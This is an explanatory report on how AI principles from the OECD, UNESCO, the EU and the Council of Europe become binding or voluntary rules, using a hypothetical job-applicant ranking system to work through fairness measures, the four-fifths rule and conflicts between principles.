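# Value-based principles for high-risk AI and how they become regulation and self-regulation

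## Background: values, risks and the kinds of norm that follow from them

Most efforts to govern artificial intelligence (AI) start from a list of values. Governments, international bodies and companies have all written such lists, which commonly include fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. These values are hard to object to, but a company building or buying a particular system needs to know what they require it to do, who will check, and what happens if it does nothing. Lawmakers, standards bodies and companies have responded with risk management procedures, statutes, technical standards and voluntary commitments. These differ greatly in how specific they are and in who, if anyone, can enforce them.

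Dozens of lists of AI principles appeared between 2016 and 2019. The first intergovernmental one was the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted in May 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Binding law followed in 2024. Colorado's governor signed a broad state law in May, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with the guidelines and recommendations that most regulators were still producing. Colorado's legislature later moved its law's start date from February to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a slimmer replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI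 Landscape*. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's heaviest duties, some until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028, in what the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) counts as the first formal amendments to the Act.

### A system that ranks job applicants

A large retailer, for example, might receive far more job applications than its recruiters can read, and buy a ranking system from a software company. The European Commission's guidance page *Employment* describes such a tool. The system takes in CVs, skills, education, past placements and "cognitive, social and emotional competencies". It compares them with the job description or with records of earlier hiring, and gives each candidate a score, a place in a ranking or a label such as "high fit". Recruiters use these results to draw up the shortlist. They can override the ranking,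 but the scores remain a primary input to the decision, and a recruiter in a hurry may never open a low-ranked application.

European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the AI Act's names for the two companies. The software company is the provider because it develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A retailer that built the tool in-house would be both. A third company may also be involved, since a software firm can build its ranking tool on another company's general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, which can perform many different tasks.

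Applicants have the most to lose, since they did not choose the system and may not know it exists. The Commission's example of harm is a tool that ranks candidates of one gender, or candidates with disabilities, low enough to exclude them. A system that compares applicants with historical hiring data can cause this kind of harm by copying earlier recruiters' preferences.

Fairness is therefore the first value at issue. Privacy also matters, because the system handles a lot of personal data, some of it about people's emotions. Transparency matters because a rejected applicant may want to know the reason. Human oversight concerns whether the recruiters really decide anything, and accountability concerns whether the vendor or the retailer is responsible for a bad ranking. Physical safety hardly arises, but reliability does, because software that misreads foreign diplomas harms people even without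 any prejudice.

### Values, principles and risks

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from the input it receives how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The AI Act uses nearly the same words. Because the definition requires inference, it covers a system that has learned from ten years of hiring records which CVs to favour, but ordinarily not a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience using a formula a manager typed in. Colorado's new act, as summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), instead covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output, including rankings and scores, that helps someone decide about an individual.

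A value is something worth protecting, such as fairness. A principle is a general statement that people should respect a value, and it leaves open what conduct would satisfy it. Under the OECD's principle on human rights, for instance, everyone who plays an active part in building or running AI should respect non-discrimination and equality. The retailer and its vendor could both endorse that principle without changing their software. A rule, such as "Tell rejected applicants within 30 days", is specific enough that an inspector can check compliance without weighing values.

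The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. For applicants with disabilities, the risk from the ranking system depends on how often it pushes qualified people down the list and how much that harms them. The definition assumes that somebody can estimate both probability and severity. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black to object that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, where nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact. The ranking system is one of the easier cases because its provider can count how many disabled applicants it drops, although the count requires sensitive data that EU law allows companies to process for this purpose only exceptionally and under strict safeguards. It is much harder to quantify how a missed job affects the next ten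 years of someone's life.

When lawmakers use estimates of risk to decide whom to regulate and how heavily, scholars speak of risk-based regulation. Fry traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers wanted an answer to complaints of over-regulation: put the effort where non-compliance would do most damage and let lower-risk businesses get on with their work. From Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry takes five tasks that every such regulator faces:

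- define to whom or to what the risk exists
- define what level of risk is tolerable
- assess the risk
- sort it into categories
- tie the categories to institutions and resources

The first two are value judgements, even when calculations follow. They are fairly well settled in European meat inspection, where the risk is to public health and inspectors measure it by the presence of bacteria such as salmonella. Hiring has no equally settled measure of unfairness.

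A high-risk AI system is one that a law subjects to extra duties because of the harm its use could do. The exact test differs from law to law. Under the AI Act, the Commission counts the ranking tool as high-risk, but not a tool that only books interview slots. Both the retailer and its vendor have extra duties. *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, lists risk assessments, technical documentation, bias testing, human oversight, transparency disclosures and continuous monitoring. These duties do not bind either company yet, because they start on 2 December 2027 for job-ranking tools.

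### Who writes a norm and who can enforce it

Binding law is law that a court or regulator can enforce. For example, Colorado's attorney general can take a company to court for breaking the state's act. Soft law sets expectations that no court or regulator can enforce, and the OECD's principles are the standard example in AI. OECD Decisions bind every member country that did not abstain, but the OECD issued its AI principles as a Recommendation, which it describes as "not legally binding". A Recommendation is a political commitment, with an expectation that governments will do their best to follow it. This is still useful because a government that has signed up has to explain itself to its peers, but a rejected applicant cannot sue over it.

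Self-regulation means norms that firms or an industry write, apply and police themselves. Makers of hiring software, for instance, would be self-regulating if they agreed on a code for bias testing and heard complaints about one another. In co-regulation, industry helps to write or apply the norms and the state gives them legal effect. For example, under the *General Provisions for Audiovisual Media Services* in the EU's directive on audiovisual media, governments encourage industry codes of conduct, but the codes must provide for independent monitoring and effective, proportionate sanctions.

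The line between binding and voluntary norms is not always sharp. The think tank interface points out that the codes of conduct under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, are formally voluntary but operate inside a binding framework and can have legal consequences in practice. If a platform declines to join one, a regulator may later ask about that decision.

The EU's institutions defined self-regulation and co-regulation in a 2003 agreement, which is reproduced in Voermans (2003), *European parliament council commission interinstitutional agreement on better law-making*. Self-regulation is the possibility for businesses, unions or associations to adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". Co-regulation exists where a legislative act entrusts such parties with attaining objectives that the legislature has defined. Under the agreement, neither method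 was to apply where fundamental rights or important political options were at stake. A newer agreement replaced it in 2016, so this limit no longer has force of its own. The reasoning behind it still bears on the ranking system, because discrimination in hiring is a matter of fundamental rights and the EU now leaves much of the detail of preventing it to technical standards that industry experts help to write.

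A norm's legal force is separate from how much it demands. The AI Act originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended this duty, so that they need only take measures to support that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level of it in anyone. The duty is still legally binding, but it is now very hard to breach. Conversely, a voluntary technical standard can contain many pages of exact instructions that no firm has to follow.

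### From a value to a consequence

Six steps lead from a value to a consequence for a firm: value, principle, requirement, technical standard, check and sanction. Fairness in EU law can be traced through all six. The value is fairness, and the principle is the OECD's call to respect non-discrimination. The requirement is the AI Act's obligation on the provider of a high-risk system to set up practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This is far narrower than "be fair", but it does not specify which test the vendor's engineers should run or how large a gap between men's and women's scores is too large.

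A technical standard can fill that gap. It is a document, usually from a standards body, that sets out methods engineers can follow. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Before the sale, a conformity assessment demonstrates whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Afterwards, national authorities monitor the market. As a last step, authorities can fine the provider, pull the system from the market or order its recall from customers such as the retailer.

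A norm can stop at any of these steps. A company that puts "fairness" in its mission statement and does no more has stopped at the value. The OECD's text mostly stops at principles and relies on governments to go further. The AI Act's high-risk duties stalled at requirements. By 2026 these had been law for two years, but the technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to check compliance. The EU's legislators gave both delays as reasons for postponing the start date for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

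Not every norm passes through all six steps. Colorado's treatment of transparency goes from requirement to sanction without relying on a technical standard. The OECD's principle calls for plain information about how a system reached its output "where feasible and useful". Colorado's act turns a similar idea into a duty with a deadline. From January 2027, a deployer whose system contributes to rejecting an applicant has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the system's role. The applicant can also ask for a human to reconsider. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules clarifying what the disclosure must contain, and companies must keep records for at least three years to show compliance.

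Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, however, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation if a fix seems possible. A retailer that sends no notices until it is caught may well pay no penalty.

Legislatures can also weaken norms. Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, and deployers to carry out annual impact assessments. The legislature dropped both requirements in the 2026 replacement, before either took effect.

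## The principles proposed for AI and how far they agree

Lawmakers turning a principle into a legal duty have to start from its wording, which is often less precise than the short list of values suggests. Later laws and treaties borrowed from the OECD's principles. By May 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed them, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

### The OECD's five principles

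In its Recommendation, the OECD advises governments to promote and implement the principles, and it calls on all "AI actors" to do the same according to their roles. AI actors include everyone with an active part in a system's life, from design to retirement, so both the retailer and its vendor qualify. However, only governments have signed up to the Recommendation, and neither company has promised to follow the principles.

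The principle on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being is the loosest. It says that "stakeholders" should pursue outcomes such as greater creativity, less inequality and protected natural environments. The OECD defines stakeholders as everyone involved in AI systems or affected by them, even indirectly. Read literally, the principle gives an applicant rejected by an AI system the same responsibility as the system's vendor. Almost any company could probably also point to something it does that fits the principle.

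The principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values applies only to AI actors. It covers most of the values at stake in hiring: non-discrimination, equality, dignity, privacy, fairness, social justice and internationally recognised labour rights. AI actors should protect these values with safeguards such as human oversight, including against misuse and use outside a system's intended purpose. For example, the retailer might use a tool built for warehouse jobs to rank candidates for management. The safeguards need only be "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art", and a vendor could reasonably argue that the state of the art includes no settled test for a fair ranking.

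Under the OECD's transparency and explainability principle, AI actors should provide "meaningful information" so that people can understand broadly what AI systems can and cannot do, know when they are dealing with one, understand a particular output, and challenge an output that harms them. The phrase "where feasible and useful" qualifies only the explanation of particular outputs. On this wording, a vendor whose model is too complex to explain should still give a rejected applicant enough information to contest the result, but the OECD does not say how.

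Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe", and mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Apart from the general call on AI actors, the principle does not specify who should make systems safe or build these mechanisms. It also allows some risk, since it rules out only "unreasonable" safety or security risks in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. Whoever applies the principle has to decide what is reasonable.

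Accountability is the most concrete of the five principles. AI actors are responsible for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles. They should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that someone can analyse an output or answer questions about it. They should also manage risk systematically in every phase of the system's life.

These qualifiers are there because the same few paragraphs have to fit a hiring tool, a chatbot and a cancer scanner in dozens of legal systems. *Evolving with innovation* defends the principles' non-binding status on similar grounds, arguing that each government can adapt them to local conditions at a manageable pace. However, every qualifier also postpones a decision. Courts eventually decide what "reasonable" means in a statute, but no court will do that for "unreasonable" in the Recommendation, so each reader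 can interpret it as they prefer.

### Who should manage risk after the 2024 revision

The OECD's 2019 AI principles included traceability and risk management under robustness, security and safety. After a five-year review, the OECD (2024) concluded that accountability was "the most appropriate Principle for these concepts", and its Council moved them there in May 2024.

The OECD's revision moved risk management from the safety heading to accountability. The 2019 version had already addressed risk management to AI actors, but under a safety heading, a company that only buys software could easily treat it as a job for the vendor's engineers. Under accountability, it is part of what every AI actor answers for, in line with "their roles, the context, and their ability to act". The revision also widened the list of risks, which now includes human rights, labour rights and intellectual property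 alongside bias, privacy, safety and security.

In the hiring example, the vendor can test the model on CVs from disabled applicants and retrain it if they score too low. The retailer cannot retrain the model, but it can monitor who is shortlisted, report odd patterns to the vendor and stop using the tool. The OECD now also calls for co-operation with suppliers of AI knowledge and resources, which would include the company whose general-purpose model the vendor built on. It also calls for "responsible business conduct", which is the subject of separate OECD due diligence guidance.

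The revision does not divide the work. Suppose the retailer assumes that the vendor has tested for gender gaps, while the vendor assumes that the retailer will check the results. Both have fallen short of the principle, but the principle offers no way to decide which should have done the test.

The OECD judged in its review that governments are implementing the Recommendation. Much of its evidence is a count of policy initiatives (1,020 in 70 jurisdictions by January 2024) and of national AI strategies (in 41 of the countries that had signed up). Governments report these initiatives themselves, and a programme to fund AI research counts as much as one against discrimination. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is better evidence of influence. The OECD also sees its principles reflected in the cross-sectoral principles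 of Israel and the United Kingdom.

### The EU guidelines, the UNESCO Recommendation and the Council of Europe treaty

In April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its text, an expert group that the European Commission had appointed published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group started from fundamental rights and derived four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which is roughly the idea that people should be able to find out what a system does and why. It then set out seven requirements for realising them:

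- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Despite their name, these requirements are still principles. The vendor's engineers cannot tell from "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" what to measure. The boundary between principles and requirements is also somewhat arbitrary. Pileggi (2026), in *An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks*, mapped the EU guidelines onto Australia's eight voluntary AI principles and found that accountability is a principle in one and a requirement in the other.

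UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, when it had 193 member states. The Recommendation sets out four values and ten principles. Most of the principles are familiar, but they also include proportionality, sustainability, public awareness and literacy, and "multi-stakeholder" governance. The text mainly addresses governments and is not binding, but a few passages come close to being rules. For example, an inspector could check compliance with the passage against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance more easily than respect for human dignity.

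The only treaty among these texts comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention contains seven principles: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. For most of them, each state "shall adopt or maintain measures". "Shall" is stronger than the OECD's "should", but the states choose the measures. The wording is looser for reliability, which states must promote only "as appropriate", and for safe innovation, where the treaty only calls on them to enable supervised test environments.

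A rejected applicant might benefit more from the chapter on remedies. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, states must ensure that people get enough information to contest decisions it made or substantially informed, and that they can complain to an authority. States have these duties only to the extent that their other international obligations already require remedies.

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, such as the retailer, each state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a Dutch government treaty database, reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies, Ukraine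 will take other measures, and the EU will apply them to companies through the AI Act. A job applicant in the EU therefore gains little from the treaty until the Act's duties for hiring tools start in December 2027.

States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. The treaty also excludes national defence entirely, along with most research on systems that nobody can use yet. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported commentators' complaints that the treaty has loopholes and lacks enforcement mechanisms. The text largely supports these complaints. Its main check is that states report to one another within two years of joining and periodically after that. No body can fine a state or a company under the treaty, so penalties would have to come from domestic law.

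The treaty is also not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May, and Overheid.nl still listed no other ratification in late October. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty takes effect at least three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more parties must ratify, at least three of them members, and the treaty could take effect in February 2027 at the earliest. France, Germany and Italy have not signed themselves and are covered only through the EU, although a Council of Europe leaflet counts every G7 country as a signatory.

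| Issuer and text | Principles | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | Five: inclusive growth and well-being; rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness and safety; accountability | Governments and AI actors | Soft law |
| EU expert group, Ethics Guidelines (2019) | Four: autonomy; prevention of harm; fairness; explicability. Seven requirements follow | Anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI | Voluntary |
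| UNESCO, Recommendation (2021) | Ten, including proportionality, fairness, sustainability, human oversight and literacy, under four values | Mainly governments | Soft law |
| Council of Europe, Framework Convention (2024) | Seven: dignity and autonomy; transparency and oversight; accountability; equality; privacy; reliability; safe innovation | States, which choose how to cover private companies | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |

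All four texts include transparency, fairness, privacy, accountability, human oversight and some form of safety or reliability. The drafting bodies share many member countries and worked within about five years of one another, which may partly explain the overlap.

### What the counting studies found

Several research groups have used larger samples to check whether AI principles agree as much as they appear to. In the best-known count, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents and coded their contents by hand. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, a document had to come from an institution, refer explicitly to AI in its title or description, express a moral preference for some course of action, and be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

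Jobin and colleagues grouped the principles in 84 documents under eleven headings. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six each appeared in fewer than half: beneficence in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. They called the top five a "global convergence", although no heading appeared in every document. They also reported substantial disagreement over what the principles mean and how to put them into practice.

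Jessica Fjeld of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center began a similar project out of frustration. In a 2020 interview with the Center, Fjeld recalled hearing of new AI principles "every other day" in early 2018 and recognising the vocabulary without knowing how similar the documents were. *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, by Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, compared 36 prominent documents and grouped 47 principles into eight themes: fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability, human control over the technology, the professional responsibility of the people who build it, and support for human values. In 2023, Corrêa and colleagues compared 200 documents and found 17 recurring principles.

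Researchers reading similar documents found eleven, eight or seventeen categories of principles. None of these numbers is wrong, because each depends on how finely the researchers grouped the words.

### What shared words can show

Word counts are good evidence that organisations are thinking about the same topics. *Time for AI (Ethics) Maturity Model Is Now* (2021) suggests that guidelines have developed into a "common language" for discussing AI ethics. This is useful because when the retailer's lawyers ask an American vendor about transparency and bias, the vendor will at least recognise the questions.

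The number of documents that mention a principle is weak evidence that people want the same thing. Jobin and colleagues placed equality, non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, redress and the distribution of benefits all under justice and fairness. A software company that promises unbiased models and a trade union that demands an appeal for every rejected applicant would both count as supporting that principle. Transparency was similarly broad, with some documents calling for disclosure of source code and others for disclosure of how a system uses data, what its limitations are or who is responsible for it. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while the private sector mostly proposed technical solutions.

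*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that people can agree that fairness matters and still disagree fundamentally about whether it concerns only processes or also outcomes, including who benefits from the technology. Someone concerned with process might accept the ranking system if it scores every CV by the same method and ignores gender, while someone concerned with outcomes would want to know how many women it shortlists. The Council of Europe's treaty includes both ideas. One paragraph covers the prohibition of discrimination, and the next commits states to measures aimed at "fair, just and equitable outcomes", but only in line with their existing human rights obligations.

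*Evolving with innovation* explains that the OECD used specific terms such as "fairness" instead of the word "ethics" because ethics depends on values that vary between cultures. But ideas of fairness also vary between cultures, so using that term doesn't solve the problem.

Counting also treats each document as separate, even when several come from the same organisation. The list of Jobin and colleagues contains three annual reports from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York; two editions of the same design guide from the engineering association IEEE; and two documents each from IBM, Intel and Microsoft. A brief mention of privacy counts as much as a chapter on it. The three studies are also not independent confirmations, since they drew on many of the same well-known texts.

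### Whose principles they are

The sample leans heavily towards rich countries. Of the 84 documents, 20 came from the United States, 14 from the United Kingdom, and 19 from EU institutions and member states. No country in Africa or South America had issued one on its own, and the sample includes none from China. Companies wrote the most documents, with 19, followed by government agencies with 18, while federations of trade unions wrote one.

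This imbalance partly reflects who was writing principles in 2019 and partly the search, which was limited to five European languages and would miss a Chinese or Brazilian guideline that nobody had translated. The sample of 84 documents is also small compared with later counts. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) put the number of AI policy recommendations, guidelines and strategies at over 600. The sample also predates the UNESCO Recommendation and the Council of Europe treaty, both of which involved many more governments. "Global convergence" is therefore a fair description of what mostly Western institutions were writing by 2019, but the study is weaker evidence of opinion elsewhere.

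### What the lists omit or dispute

The early lists seldom required outside checks. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared guidelines and found only four that addressed certification of AI products. Certification would let a retailer buy a ranking tool that someone other than the vendor had examined.

The principles cover labour unevenly. The OECD includes labour rights among the values that AI actors should respect and the risks they should manage, but it addresses fair transitions for displaced workers and fair sharing of AI's benefits only in its recommendations for governments. The Council of Europe's treaty mentions employment only in its preamble. Solidarity, which covers social security and cohesion, appeared least often in the count by Jobin and colleagues. A retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants could follow most of these texts without considering what happens to the recruiters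 it no longer needs.

The environment has become more prominent in AI principles since 2019, when sustainability appeared in one document in six. The EU expert group included environmental well-being among its seven requirements, UNESCO made a flourishing environment one of its four values, and the OECD added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability in 2024. In the treaty, however, the environment appears only in the preamble and in an article on public consultation, as one of several considerations. None of these texts limits the energy or water an AI system may use.

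Catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI, is the most contested omission. *Evolving with innovation* presents the OECD's choice as deliberate: the principles deal with "tangible" risks such as privacy violations and cybersecurity, while the OECD handles "hypothetical scenarios" through other work, such as horizon scanning. This focuses the principles on harms that companies can observe today, but it leaves out harms that would have to be prevented before they ever occurred. The 2024 text covers part of the problem, because a mechanism for overriding or decommissioning a system that behaves in undesired ways would be useful in a catastrophe as well as for a faulty hiring tool.

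The counting studies make this gap hard to see. Jobin and colleagues' sample included a report on the malicious use of AI from several institutes that study extreme risks, as well as the Future of Life Institute's AI principles, which mention catastrophic and existential risks. But their coding scheme has no heading for such risks, so a warning about human extinction and a promise to keep customer software secure would both fall under non-maleficence.

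## Why a principle does not by itself tell a developer what to do

Suppose the vendor of the ranking system sincerely endorses the OECD's principle on fairness. Someone at the company still has to tell an engineer what to build. "Make the ranking fair" is not specific enough, because there are several ways to measure fairness and a system that passes one test can fail another. In hiring, this difficulty is partly a matter of arithmetic. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for applying AI ethics, lists such differences of interpretation among the reasons for the large gap between principles and practice.

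### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

In a hypothetical hiring round, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the retailer to become warehouse supervisors, and the system recommends 500 of the men and 200 of the women for interview. The selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants that the system recommends, is 50% for men and 20% for women. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher one is 0.4.

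The best-known American test of hiring procedures uses this ratio. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, publishes it in guidelines from 1978. If the selection rate for one sex, race or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disproportionately harms the group with the lower rate. The ranking system falls well short, since it would have to recommend at least 400 women to pass. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the law behind this test may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

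An inspector can calculate the ratio without any theory of fairness, but the guidelines leave room for judgement around it. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. If the numbers are small, or a special recruiting programme has made the pool of female or minority applicants unusual, a larger gap may not count. An employer can still use a procedure with a clear adverse impact if it can validate the procedure, for example by showing that scores predict job performance. When two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

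The EEOC, which publishes the rule, voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind it, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, although employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination. The National Law Review reported that the government had projected in its regulatory agenda that the rescission would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. New York City's hiring law still includes similar ratios.

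The disagreement behind the vote is about how much inequality an employer should have to justify. A Justice Department opinion treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", and former EEOC leaders, interpreting the same statute, have attacked the opinion as out of line with Supreme Court precedent, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

Selection rates don't show who could do the job. Suppose the retailer had run a campaign urging women without warehouse experience to apply, and that as a result 500 of the men but only 200 of the women would make good supervisors. The vendor could argue that its system is fair because the same share of the men and women it recommends, 80%, would do the job well. A rejected applicant might care more about whether suitable men and women have the same chance of an interview.

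*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed how such measures constrain one another. It grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their likelihood of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The program's maker replied, also correctly, that the label was equally accurate for both groups. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. Chouldechova proved that when reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect label that is equally accurate for both must produce unequal error rates.

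The proof rests on one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the hiring example, the terms have these meanings:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group's applicants who would do the job well
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of recommended applicants who would do the job well
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the system does not recommend
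- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it recommends anyway

Suppose the positive predictive value is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2 for both groups. The men's base rate is 0.5, so their false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. The women's base rate is 0.2, so their false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%.

Counting the applicants gives the same answer. The system recommends 400 of the 500 suitable men. Those 400 are 80% of the men it recommends, so it also recommends 100 of the 500 unsuitable men, or 20%. Among the women, it recommends 160 of the 200 suitable applicants and 40 of the 800 unsuitable ones, or 5%. An unsuitable man is therefore four times as likely as an unsuitable woman to get an interview.

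The vendor can choose which measure looks bad. Two deliberately crude adjustments show how:

| System | Recommended (men, women) | Ratio of selection rates | PPV (men, women) | FPR (men, women) | FNR (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500, 200 | 0.40 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% | 20%, 20% |
| Recommend 120 more unsuitable women | 500, 320 | 0.64 | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Drop half of the recommended men at random | 250, 200 | 0.80 | 80%, 80% | 10%, 5% | 60%, 20% |

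Adding unsuitable women equalises both error rates, but recruiters would soon notice that half of the recommended women cannot do the job, and might start to ignore the system's recommendations of women. Dropping men at random barely reaches the four-fifths threshold and turns away another 200 men who would have been good supervisors.

Neither a better algorithm nor deleting gender from the CVs can remove the conflict, because the equation holds for the counts that any system produces. PPV and both error rates can be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the system never recommends an unsuitable person. A more accurate system would still help. If the PPV rose to 95% for both groups and the FNR stayed at 20%, the false positive rates would fall to about 4% for men and 1% for women. Far fewer unsuitable people would get interviews, but an unsuitable man would still be four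 times as likely to get one as an unsuitable woman.

Chouldechova also describes a parallel result by Kleinberg and colleagues for scores, which the ranking system produces too. If a given score means the same chance of success for men and women, then in general the average score cannot be equal for suitable men and suitable women and also equal for unsuitable men and unsuitable women.

Choosing a measure therefore means deciding who should bear the errors. The retailer pays for wasted interviews, so it will probably care most about PPV. Suitable applicants lose most from false negatives. Someone who thinks these jobs have gone to men for too long may want equal selection rates, a measure that Chouldechova considers well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting crime. The equation shows how each choice affects the other measures, but not which choice is best, because fairness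 is, in Chouldechova's words, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

Real hiring is harder than the example because nobody knows the base rates. The retailer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, and it judges those it hired partly by their managers' ratings, which may be biased. A base rate can also reflect earlier unfairness. If the retailer seldom let women supervise a warehouse, few women will have the experience it now asks for.

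### When two principles conflict

Every calculation above requires the vendor to know which applicants are women. To run the same tests for ethnicity or disability, it needs information that many people would rather not give an employer. A vendor that collects none of this information protects applicants' privacy but cannot tell whether its system discriminates.

American and European law deal with this conflict differently. Under the EEOC's guidelines, employers are expected to keep records of how their hiring procedures affect each sex, race and ethnic group, and to safeguard those records against improper use. If an employer has not kept them and employs unusually few people from one of these groups, agencies may infer that its hiring has an adverse impact. EU law gives more weight to privacy and makes only a narrow exception for bias testing.

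The American approach is changing here too. On 8 December the EEOC also voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). The law firm Seyfarth reports that Commissioner Kotagal had earlier defended collecting such data for analysing disparate impact, and that Chair Lucas had replied by citing the Justice Department's opinion. Their exchange concerned disparate impact more than privacy, but the vote still leaves the agency with less data.

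Careful design reduces some conflicts. Since January 2026, California has required employers to store the demographic data they collect for pay reports separately from personnel records, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The vendor could similarly keep applicants' gender in a file that only its testers can open. The ranking model and the recruiters would not have access to it, but the file could still leak.

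Transparency and security can conflict as well. A rejected applicant needs to know what counted against them to contest the result. But anyone who knows exactly how the system weighs a CV can tailor one to score well, and full details of the model would help an attacker find weaknesses. The vendor could tell each applicant the main reasons for their result and show the whole model only to an auditor who has promised confidentiality, but applicants would then have to trust the auditor.

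Medical ethics has long dealt with such conflicts. Its best-known approach, principlism, starts from four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains that these must be specified and balanced. Specifying a principle means narrowing it for a type of case, so that "respect privacy" might become "use gender data only for testing, and delete it after a year". Balancing principles means weighing them against each other in a particular case. Decision-makers also look for coherence between the principles, the narrower rules and the facts.

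A fixed ranking of principles would be quicker to apply, but Mittelstadt points out that no universally accepted one exists. Such a ranking would probably also work badly, because always putting privacy first would prevent anyone from testing for bias, and always putting testing first would let the vendor demand every applicant's medical records.

Mittelstadt argues that agreement on a principle does not carry over to the requirements that people derive from it, so each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification. For example, many governments have endorsed the OECD's principles, but none has endorsed the vendor's one-year deletion rule.

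### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

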